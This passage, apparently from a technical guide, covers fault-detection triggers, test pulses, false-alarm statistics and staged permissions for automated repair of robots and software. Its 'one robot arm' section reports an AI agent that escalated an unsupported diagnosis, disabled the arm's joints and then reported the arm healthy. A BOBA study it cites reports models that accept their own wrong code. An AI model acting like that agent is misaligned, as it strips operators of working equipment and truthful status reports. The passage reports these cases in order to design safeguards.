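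The trigger fired in 454 of 640 faulty episodes (71%) and in none of the 64 fault-free episodes held out for testing. The method in the previous section gives an upper bound of about 4.6% per episode on its false-trigger rate. The evaluators gave the trigger information about whether each episode had sensor noise, which an operator might not know.

The 71% isn't one minus the miss rate defined above, because the robot walked successfully without repair in 259 of the faulty episodes. The detector could have missed anywhere from 0 to 186 of the 381 episodes in which the robot failed.

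The median time to fire was 5.48 seconds, but this is a poor measure of detection delay because every fault was present from the first step and 444 of the 454 signals came at the earliest moment the rule allowed. A fault that begins later could take much longer to detect, because the lower quartile is taken over the whole episode so far. If healthy seconds stay below the threshold, about three-quarters of all seconds must contain the fault before the detector fires. A fault that begins after one healthy minute would then take about three minutes to detect.

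Ziegler and colleagues ran a separate offline test of diagnosis. Given 16 recordings of each fault, the method named the correct sensor for 27 of 37 faults. This is not a detection rate, because the test assumed that a fault was present. A second model predicted the robot's normal actions almost as well but identified only 5 of the 37 faults, so a model that predicts a healthy machine well may still be poor at identifying faults.

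### Faults that ordinary operation cannot reveal

Suppose the small vehicle drifts for hours with its thruster off while it records underwater sound. With $u = 0$, the model predicts a next speed of $0.75v$ whether the thruster is healthy or has lost half its push. The weak thruster therefore produces no residual, and the operator discovers the fault only when the vehicle has to travel home against a current.

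Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change *dormant*. Let $\pi_0$ be the current policy, the rule by which the machine chooses its commands, and let $\mathbb{P}_T$ be the probability distribution of all its records up to time $T$. A change is dormant if

$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{healthy},\,T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{changed},\,T}$$

for every $T$ from the change until the next task begins. This holds, for example, if the policy never puts the machine in a situation where the healthy and changed versions would behave differently.

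Under this condition, the total variation distance between healthy and faulty records, introduced in "Choosing what should set off the trigger", is zero. A trigger that fires on 1% of healthy runs therefore fires on exactly 1% of runs with a dormant fault. More data or a better rule won't help, so to detect the fault, someone has to make the machine do something different.

### Sending a test pulse

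Nguyen and Huynh use short test pulses, each aimed at one actuator. Suppose the small vehicle starts at rest and runs its thruster at $u = 0.2$ for two seconds. It should reach speeds of 0.100 and 0.175 if it is healthy, or 0.070 and 0.1225 if it has lost 30% of its thrust. The fault's signature is the second prediction minus the first, $\mathbf{h} = (-0.030, -0.0525)$.

If the measured speeds are 0.07 and 0.12, the residuals from the healthy prediction are $\mathbf{r} = (-0.030, -0.055)$. The *matched-response score* measures how far the residuals extend in the direction of the signature:

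$$S = \frac{\langle \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{h} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert} \approx 0.063$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. $\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert$ is the signature's length, about 0.060. Dividing $S$ by this length again gives 1.04, which corresponds to a thrust loss of about 31%. Weed on the hull would barely affect this score, because a vehicle starting from rest has little drag.

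The method sorts scores into a few groups. Calibration runs show how often each group occurs on a healthy machine and under each fault. With a healthy spread of 0.02, about 2% of pulses would score above 0.06 on a healthy vehicle, 3% on one with weed and 50% on one with a 30% loss of thrust.

Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each fault location $h$ after a score in group $C$:

$$b_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{p(C \mid h)\, b(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(C \mid h')\, b(h')}$$

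If the engineer starts with probabilities of 90% for a healthy vehicle, 5% for weed and 5% for a weak thruster, one score above 0.06 raises the probability of a weak thruster to 56%, and a second raises it to 97%. When several actuators need testing, the method picks the pulse with the largest expected reduction in risk to future tasks relative to the resources it uses.

Nguyen and Huynh tested this on six simulated robots. In four-fifths of the trials, an actuator that the current task didn't use lost 65% of its effect at a random time. The method could send at most one pulse every five rounds, which allowed roughly three to seven pulses between the loss and the next task.

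| Simulated robot | Actuators that might be weak | Detected | Detected with randomly chosen pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 30.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 3.5% |

Detection was poor on the humanoid, at least partly because a handful of pulses can't cover 16 actuators. Another way of choosing pulses did better there, at 24%. On four of the robots combined, the method's detection rate rose from 20% of the changes with two chances to send a pulse to 48% with four and 69% with six. In another comparison, its average detection delay was 14.9 rounds, compared with 20.3 for random pulses.

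The method set its alarm threshold using 2,000 healthy trials, with a target of false alarms in at most 5% of trials. The paper gives no false-alarm rate measured on fresh healthy trials, so readers can't check whether the method met this target. If the false-alarm rate for random pulses on the humanoid was close to 5%, their 3.5% detection rate would be no better than chance. The method had also learned the signature of the exact 65% loss used in the test, which makes its detection rates higher than they would be for a loss of unknown size.

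### The cost of test pulses

Pulses use energy, wear out parts and interrupt work. Some are dangerous, such as a hard brake test on a fully loaded parcel vehicle, so the operator should schedule that test for when the vehicle is empty and nobody is behind it. Nguyen and Huynh designed some pulses to sum to zero. On a simulated power grid, for instance, when one generator's output rises, output elsewhere falls by the same amount.

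A stronger pulse gives clearer evidence but disturbs the machine more. On three simulated robots, raising the pulse strength from 0.10 to 0.25 cut the average error in estimated actuator effectiveness from 0.26 to 0.19. Raising it further to 0.35 cut the error only to 0.18. For the small vehicle, a pulse at $u = 0.6$ would put nearly every 30% loss above the 0.06 cut-off, compared with half at $u = 0.2$. It would also move the vehicle three times as far.

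Pulses need their own false-trigger test, because unchanged runs without pulses contain none of the records that the pulse trigger uses. Suppose a vehicle sends a pulse every ten minutes, day and night, and the trigger fires after two scores in a row above 0.06. If healthy pulses are independent, the trigger will fire falsely about once every 17 days. A fleet of 20 vehicles would then have more than one false trigger a day, far above the limit of 12 a year in the earlier example. A steady current could raise several scores in a row and make the rate much higher.

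Pulses can set off the ordinary trigger too. With an unlogged one-second delay in the thruster, like the one described earlier, every pulse at $u = 0.2$ would push the score past the 4.3 threshold when the pulse starts and again when it stops. The unchanged runs should therefore include pulses on the schedule used in service, with both triggers logging their signals. For a 1% limit per pulse, the test needs at least 299 independent pulses, so pulses from two days in similar water would not be enough.

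## Deciding when a trigger may start a repair

Suppose 0.5% of runs have a real fault, and a trigger fires on 90% of those runs and on 2% of healthy ones. In 10,000 runs, 50 have a fault, and 45 of them set off an alarm. The other 9,950 are healthy, and 199 of them set off an alarm. Of the 244 alarms, 45 are real, or about 18%. A fleet of 20 small vehicles making a total of 200 runs a day would have about five alarms a day, about four of them false.

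Catching more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if a trigger caught every fault, only 20% of its alarms would be real, because healthy runs far outnumber faulty ones. Halving the false-trigger rate to 1% would raise the share to 31%.

A second test can check each alarm before anyone changes the machine. For the small vehicle, it could be a short test pulse to the thruster. If the second test confirms 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, about 43 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 81% are real. The same result follows from multiplying the odds of a fault by the strength of each test:

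$$\frac{0.005}{0.995}\times\frac{0.90}{0.02}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 4.3$$

Odds of 4.3 to 1 are a probability of 81%. The second test also discards a few real alarms, so the two tests together catch 85.5% of faults instead of 90%.

### When both tests make the same mistake

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the second test confirms 5% of false alarms whatever their cause. Suppose half of the false alarms happen when the vehicle heads into a current, which lowers its speed over the bottom. The same current makes the test pulse look weak, so the second test confirms all of those alarms. About 43 real alarms and 104 false ones then remain, so only 29% are real. A pulse in each direction would help, because a current slows the vehicle one way and speeds it up the other.

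An engineer should therefore measure the second test on recorded false alarms, not on ordinary healthy runs. The test must reject 59 out of 59 false alarms for the engineer to conclude with 95% confidence that it confirms at most 5% of them. At a false-trigger rate of 2%, collecting 59 false alarms takes about 2,950 healthy runs.

A reviewer that shares the author's misunderstandings can make the opposite error and miss real faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten AI models to review finished code, including code the models had written themselves, without telling them who wrote it. Three OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

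None of the ten models would make a good second test, even when reviewing other models' code. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of wrong code and 8% of correct code. A second test with those rates would raise the share of alarms that are real from 18% to about 40%, but it would discard more than three-quarters of the real alarms.

### The break-even probability

Let $p$ be the probability that the machine has a failure that the proposed repair would address. Let $B$ be the net benefit of a needed repair and $C$ the harm of a needless one. Compared with leaving the machine alone, repairing gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ otherwise, so it pays on average when

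$$pB - (1-p)C > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a needed repair saves six hours of failed surveys and a needless one wastes two, a repair is worthwhile only when the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being real. A confirmed alarm, at 81%, justifies a repair, but an alarm at 18% doesn't. With other estimates of harm and benefit, a repair at 18% is worthwhile only if the harm of a needless repair is less than about 23% of the benefit of a needed one, while a repair at 81% is worthwhile unless the harm is more than 4.3 times the benefit.

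$B$ must be averaged over repairs that work and repairs that don't. Cao and colleagues found that a good trigger added little when the repairer was weak. For programs written by the models Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the researchers' general monitor raised the value of a ten-day deployment from 0.38 to only 0.46 and 0.47, respectively, where 1 is the value with no change in the environment.

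The owner can also inspect the machine first. If an inspection takes time $A$ and always gives the right answer, its expected gain is $pB - A$. Inspecting is better than doing nothing when $p > A/B$, and better than an immediate repair when $p < 1 - A/C$. With a half-hour inspection in the example above, the owner should inspect when $p$ is between 8% and 75%. The owner should therefore inspect after the 18% alarm, and can go straight to repair after the confirmed alarm.

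Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculated a similar threshold for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, who gives the right cause 80% of the time. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. If $p$ is the chance that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected cost is $11 - 10p$ for acting and $6 - 1.5p$ for asking. Asking has the lower expected cost when $p$ is below about 59%. This threshold rises to 82% if a question costs 1 and drops to 24% if it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

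The robot had failed in every test, so the study doesn't cover false alarms. When a trigger starts a repair, both the alarm and the diagnosis have to be right. If 81% of confirmed alarms are real and the diagnosis is right for 60% of real failures, the repair will be the right one about 49% of the time.

These probabilities should come from test results, because a model's stated confidence can be useless. Of the six open models that Pathak and Krishna tested, one gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 on every failed grasp and another as 100. The models also didn't take into account the penalty for asking a question. One asked every time, whatever the penalty, while another asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low.

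### An experiment with false alarms

BOBA tests coding agents on chains of 20 requests to change a software project, each building on the code left by the last. In one experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that its work had failed after every failing submission and, with a fixed probability, after passing ones. The message was the same in both cases, and the agent did one round of repair after each false one. The table shows how many of 100 chains two OpenAI models completed.

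| | No messages | True messages only | 10% of passing work rejected | 50% of passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 64 | 64 | 53 |

When false messages triggered needless rounds, the agents changed the code in about 99% of them. They broke it in only 1.4% (GPT-5.6) and 1.7% (GPT-6 Astra) of these rounds, but the risk accumulated over repeated rounds. At the highest rate of false messages, GPT-5.6 went through about seven needless rounds per chain, and broken work ended 10 of its 100 chains. Needless rounds also used about a third of its model calls.

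The results give a rough break-even probability. The agents fixed 29% and 38% of the work that had really failed. If fixing a broken request does as much good as breaking a working one does harm, and model calls are free, a repair is worth starting when the chance of a real failure is above 4% to 5%. An alarm with an 18% chance of being real would easily justify a repair.

The agents in this experiment still had the conversation in which they wrote the code. When the message came in a new conversation, needless repair rounds broke passing tests more often, in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases when the agents had a 10% chance of a false message. Real repairs also succeeded less often. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 17% of failures and GPT-6.1 fixed 13%. If a repair round had a 15% chance of fixing a failure and a 7% chance of breaking working code, the threshold would be 32%, and the 18% alarm would no longer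 qualify.

Cuadron and Gupta chose at random which passing work to reject, so their study is a controlled test of what a false message does. A real trigger's false alarms instead cluster in unusual conditions, where a repair fitted to the latest data may do more harm. The message in their study also gave the agent no false diagnosis to act on.

### One robot arm, eleven hours

The best-documented case of a repair loop going wrong on hardware is a single observation. In *Octopus Protocol*, Simeon, Wei and Fan (2026) describe an AI agent that finds the devices attached to a computer, writes the code to control them, and then maintains that code. They left it in charge of a small robot arm for 11 hours and 17 minutes. Every five minutes, the agent read the logs, a camera image and its own running summary, and decided whether anything needed repair.

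After four uneventful hours, the agent fixed a server that kept crashing. It then correctly noticed that the motor in the arm's elbow was hot and sensibly limited the motor's torque. Over 19 episodes in 2 hours and 36 minutes, it kept tightening the limits and never relaxed them. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to sheared gears, tiny fractures and a fire risk, although the arm's sensors measured only position, load, voltage and temperature. The camera images didn't support the diagnosis either. The agent then cut the torque on three joints to zero and locked the arm. For the last 1 hour and 27 minutes, it reported the arm as healthy because it had disabled every joint that could show a fault.

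One run without a comparison can't show how often this happens or which part of the design caused it. Simeon and colleagues' explanation is plausible, though. The agent wrote the summary and then read it back as evidence, and no step removed old conclusions. In BOBA, each false message led to only one round of repair, and the messages didn't depend on what the agent had concluded earlier. BOBA's low rate of damage is therefore weak evidence about a loop like the one on the arm.

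Simeon and colleagues propose that each claim should cite a sensor reading and expire unless new readings support it, and that a person should confirm anything irreversible. They haven't built any of these safeguards, but their system did have a written list of permitted repairs, such as restarting a dead server or reinstalling a missing package. They report 14 episodes of listed repairs, none of which escalated. All 19 episodes with the hot motor were outside the list.

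### What a timely call is worth

Cao and colleagues also used their ten-day replays to calculate how much calling a repair agent helps. Each replay had one repair session, at the end of the first day the trigger raised an alarm. The table shows task success over the ten days, as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change, for deployments in which the change made the program fail.

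| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A perfectly timed call, on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In these domains, better triggers helped far more than better repairs. With the programs' own checks as triggers, a perfect repair agent would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in the online service.

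Calling too early can waste the only session. The language model GLM-5.2 did this in 57% of the failing online-service deployments. With GLM-5.2 as the trigger, these deployments had a value of 0.55, 0.28 less than with the general monitor.

Testing only on failing deployments makes a sensitive trigger look too good, so Cao and colleagues also included changes that did no harm. Across all 48 changed deployments of online-service programs that had their own checks, the value was 0.63 with no calls, 0.74 with the programs' checks and 0.89 with the general monitor. The monitor opened a session in 83% of these deployments, compared with 42% for the checks. Subtracting one day of full task value for each session lowers the value to 0.70 for the checks and 0.81 for the monitor. The monitor stays ahead until the deduction reaches 3.7 days of task value per session.

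When changes are rare, however, the break-even point for a session can be much lower. In Seaquest, the general monitor gained about 4.6 days of task value per failing deployment compared with never calling, but it also opened a session in 25% of ten-day deployments in which nothing changed. If 1 deployment in 100 has a harmful change and the other 99 have none, the monitor opens about 26 sessions to gain those 4.6 days, so it is worth using only if a session is equivalent to losing less than about a fifth of a day of task value. In the online service, the monitor opened no sessions when nothing changed, so rare changes wouldn't lower its break-even point in the same way.

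In the Seaquest replays, calling the agent one, two or three days after the monitor's alarm lost 0.5, 1.4 or 2.1 days of task value. Suppose a review takes one day and is always right. If an alarm has an 18% chance of being real, waiting for the review loses an expected 0.09 days, so the review is worthwhile if a needless repair would lose more than about 0.11 days. If the alarm has an 81% chance of being real, that threshold rises to about 2.1 days.

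Tolerating false calls makes sense when repair sessions are short and the owner can undo their results. In the online service, a session took the agent 42 minutes on average. Calls to programs that were still working did no harm, as the value was 0.93 without calls and 0.96 with the general monitor's calls. The owner can also restore an earlier version of a program, but can't undo physical damage such as a burnt-out motor or a vehicle's collision with a dock during a trial of its new braking model.

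### Permission in stages

A new trigger shouldn't be allowed to start repairs right away. Its owner can extend its permissions in stages, separately for each kind of repair, so a trigger might be allowed to update a drag coefficient but not to change a torque limit.

| Stage | What follows a signal | What the owner needs to see first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log only | Nothing | A frozen trigger |
| 2. Alert | A person inspects the machine | An upper bound on the false-trigger rate below the limit, and acceptable results on injected faults |
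| 3. Diagnose | Software runs tests and picks a cause from a list that includes "no fault" | Inspection records showing what share of alerts are real |
| 4. Trial repair | Software prepares a repair and tests it away from the live machine | Correct diagnoses on faulty machines, and "no fault" on healthy ones |
| 5. Deploy | The repair goes live, with the old version ready to restore | Repairs that pass their trials, a probability above the break-even point, and a rehearsed rollback |

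Stopping a machine to protect people or equipment is a separate decision from repairing it. A parcel vehicle should stop at the first credible sign of a brake fault, and the owner can then take time to decide whether to repair it.

An alert should include the readings that caused it. GPT-5.6 fixed 46% of its mistakes in one round when Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests, and 30% when they said only that the work had failed. In Cao and colleagues' Seaquest tests, however, a detailed report was no better than a bare alert, possibly because the agent could run the program in the changed game and see the failure for itself.

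The person's reply should come from a fixed list. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, one model reached 79% accuracy when the reply used wording from the model's list of causes, but only 54% when the reply described the same cause in everyday language. Another sensor may make the question unnecessary. Force readings from the arm identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, compared with at most 55% for camera images.

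A diagnosis that must choose from a list of faults will always name a fault, so the list needs a "no fault" option. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) included that option in tests of AI agents on faulty navigation software for simulated robots. The agents couldn't see the code, but they received a list of possible causes and a budget for measurements. Claude Opus 5.5 named both faults in only 10 of 50 tasks that had two.

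The models seem to have struggled mainly to predict what measurements each cause would produce. Four models given the same well-chosen measurements found the cause in 27 to 38 of 94 tasks, and in 89 to 94 when they also received a simulator's prediction for every cause on the list. The owner of the small vehicle could likewise give the diagnostic software the expected readings for a weak thruster, weed on the hull, a current and a healthy vehicle.

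All of Dan's tasks had a real fault, so an agent that never answered "no fault" would not have been penalized. An owner has to test the "no fault" option on healthy machines, including runs where the trigger fired falsely. The owner should also change the order of the options between runs, because one of Pathak and Krishna's models chose "cannot be determined" for every failed grasp when that option came last, but for only 3% to 6% when it came first.

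A trial repair needs testing on recorded data that was not used to fit it, and then in a simulator or on a spare machine. Dan's repairs had to pass unit tests and 21 simulated missions that the agents never saw. Claude Opus 5.5's repairs passed on 49 of the 50 two-fault tasks, but only 17 of those 49 removed both faults.

In an example from an earlier set of tasks, one fault made the robot steer too weakly and another removed a limit on its speed in turns. The agent corrected only the steering, and the robot then completed every test mission, but the missing speed limit may matter again when something else fails. More than half of the faults left behind were settings whose correct values the agent couldn't have looked up in the documentation.

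The trial should include the original conditions as well as the new ones, in case the change is temporary. In AppWorld, 1 of 58 repairs by Codex and 40 of 181 repairs by three open models produced a program that scored less than half the original score once the service was back to normal.

The repair should go to one vehicle first, and the rule for restoring the old version should be written beforehand. For the parcel vehicle, the running number that tracks late parcels could restart at 1 after the repair, and the old version could return if the number reaches 20 instead of 100. Three late parcels in a row would be enough to reach 20. If the repaired vehicle delivers at most 5% of its parcels late, the chance of wrongly undoing the repair is at most 5%.

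A repair should never be able to change the trigger, its threshold, the sensors or the log. The agent controlling the robot arm could disable the joints that reported faults, and the arm then looked healthy because the fault reports had stopped.

### Measuring again after a repair

A threshold is specific to one model on one machine. Suppose the small vehicle's thruster has lost 27% of its push, and the program fits a new thrust coefficient from 25 readings at $u = 0.6$. Random errors in those readings typically leave the new prediction off by 0.004, or 0.2 healthy spreads. This small error accumulates in the CUSUM from "Setting the threshold", so with the old threshold of 9.8, the average time between false triggers at that thrust would drop from 17 hours to a little over one hour.

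The worn thruster may also push less steadily. If the healthy spread has grown from 0.02 to 0.03 but the trigger still divides by 0.02, about 92% of 600-second runs will contain a score beyond 4.3, instead of 1%. Each false trigger could start another needless repair.

The repaired vehicle therefore needs a new definition of "unchanged", new calibration runs, and new test runs to measure its false-trigger rate. For a 1% limit per run, the ranking method needs at least 99 calibration runs, and the shortest acceptance plan needs another 299 runs without a false trigger. At ten runs a day, that takes about 40 working days. Until then, the trigger should go back to alerting a person. The trigger also needs a new test on injected faults, because the refit may have caused the model to treat a fault as normal.

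There is little published evidence on how triggers behave after a repair. Cao and colleagues didn't measure false alarms after a repair in their replays, and their general monitor would need new reference episodes for each repaired program.

If a technician later fits a new thruster, the repaired model will be wrong, and the trigger should fire without being counted as false. The owner can restore the original model and threshold if the new thruster passes the bench test that the old one passed when it was healthy.

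An owner who expects frequent repairs can test the repair procedure in advance instead of testing each repaired model. For example, the program might be allowed to change only the thrust coefficient, only between 0.3 and 0.5, and only after 200 readings. The engineer would apply this procedure to many vehicles with different degrees of wear and measure how often the trigger fires afterward. The test needs many separately repaired models because runs of the same model resemble each other. It would cover only repairs within those limits, and any other repair would need its own measurement.
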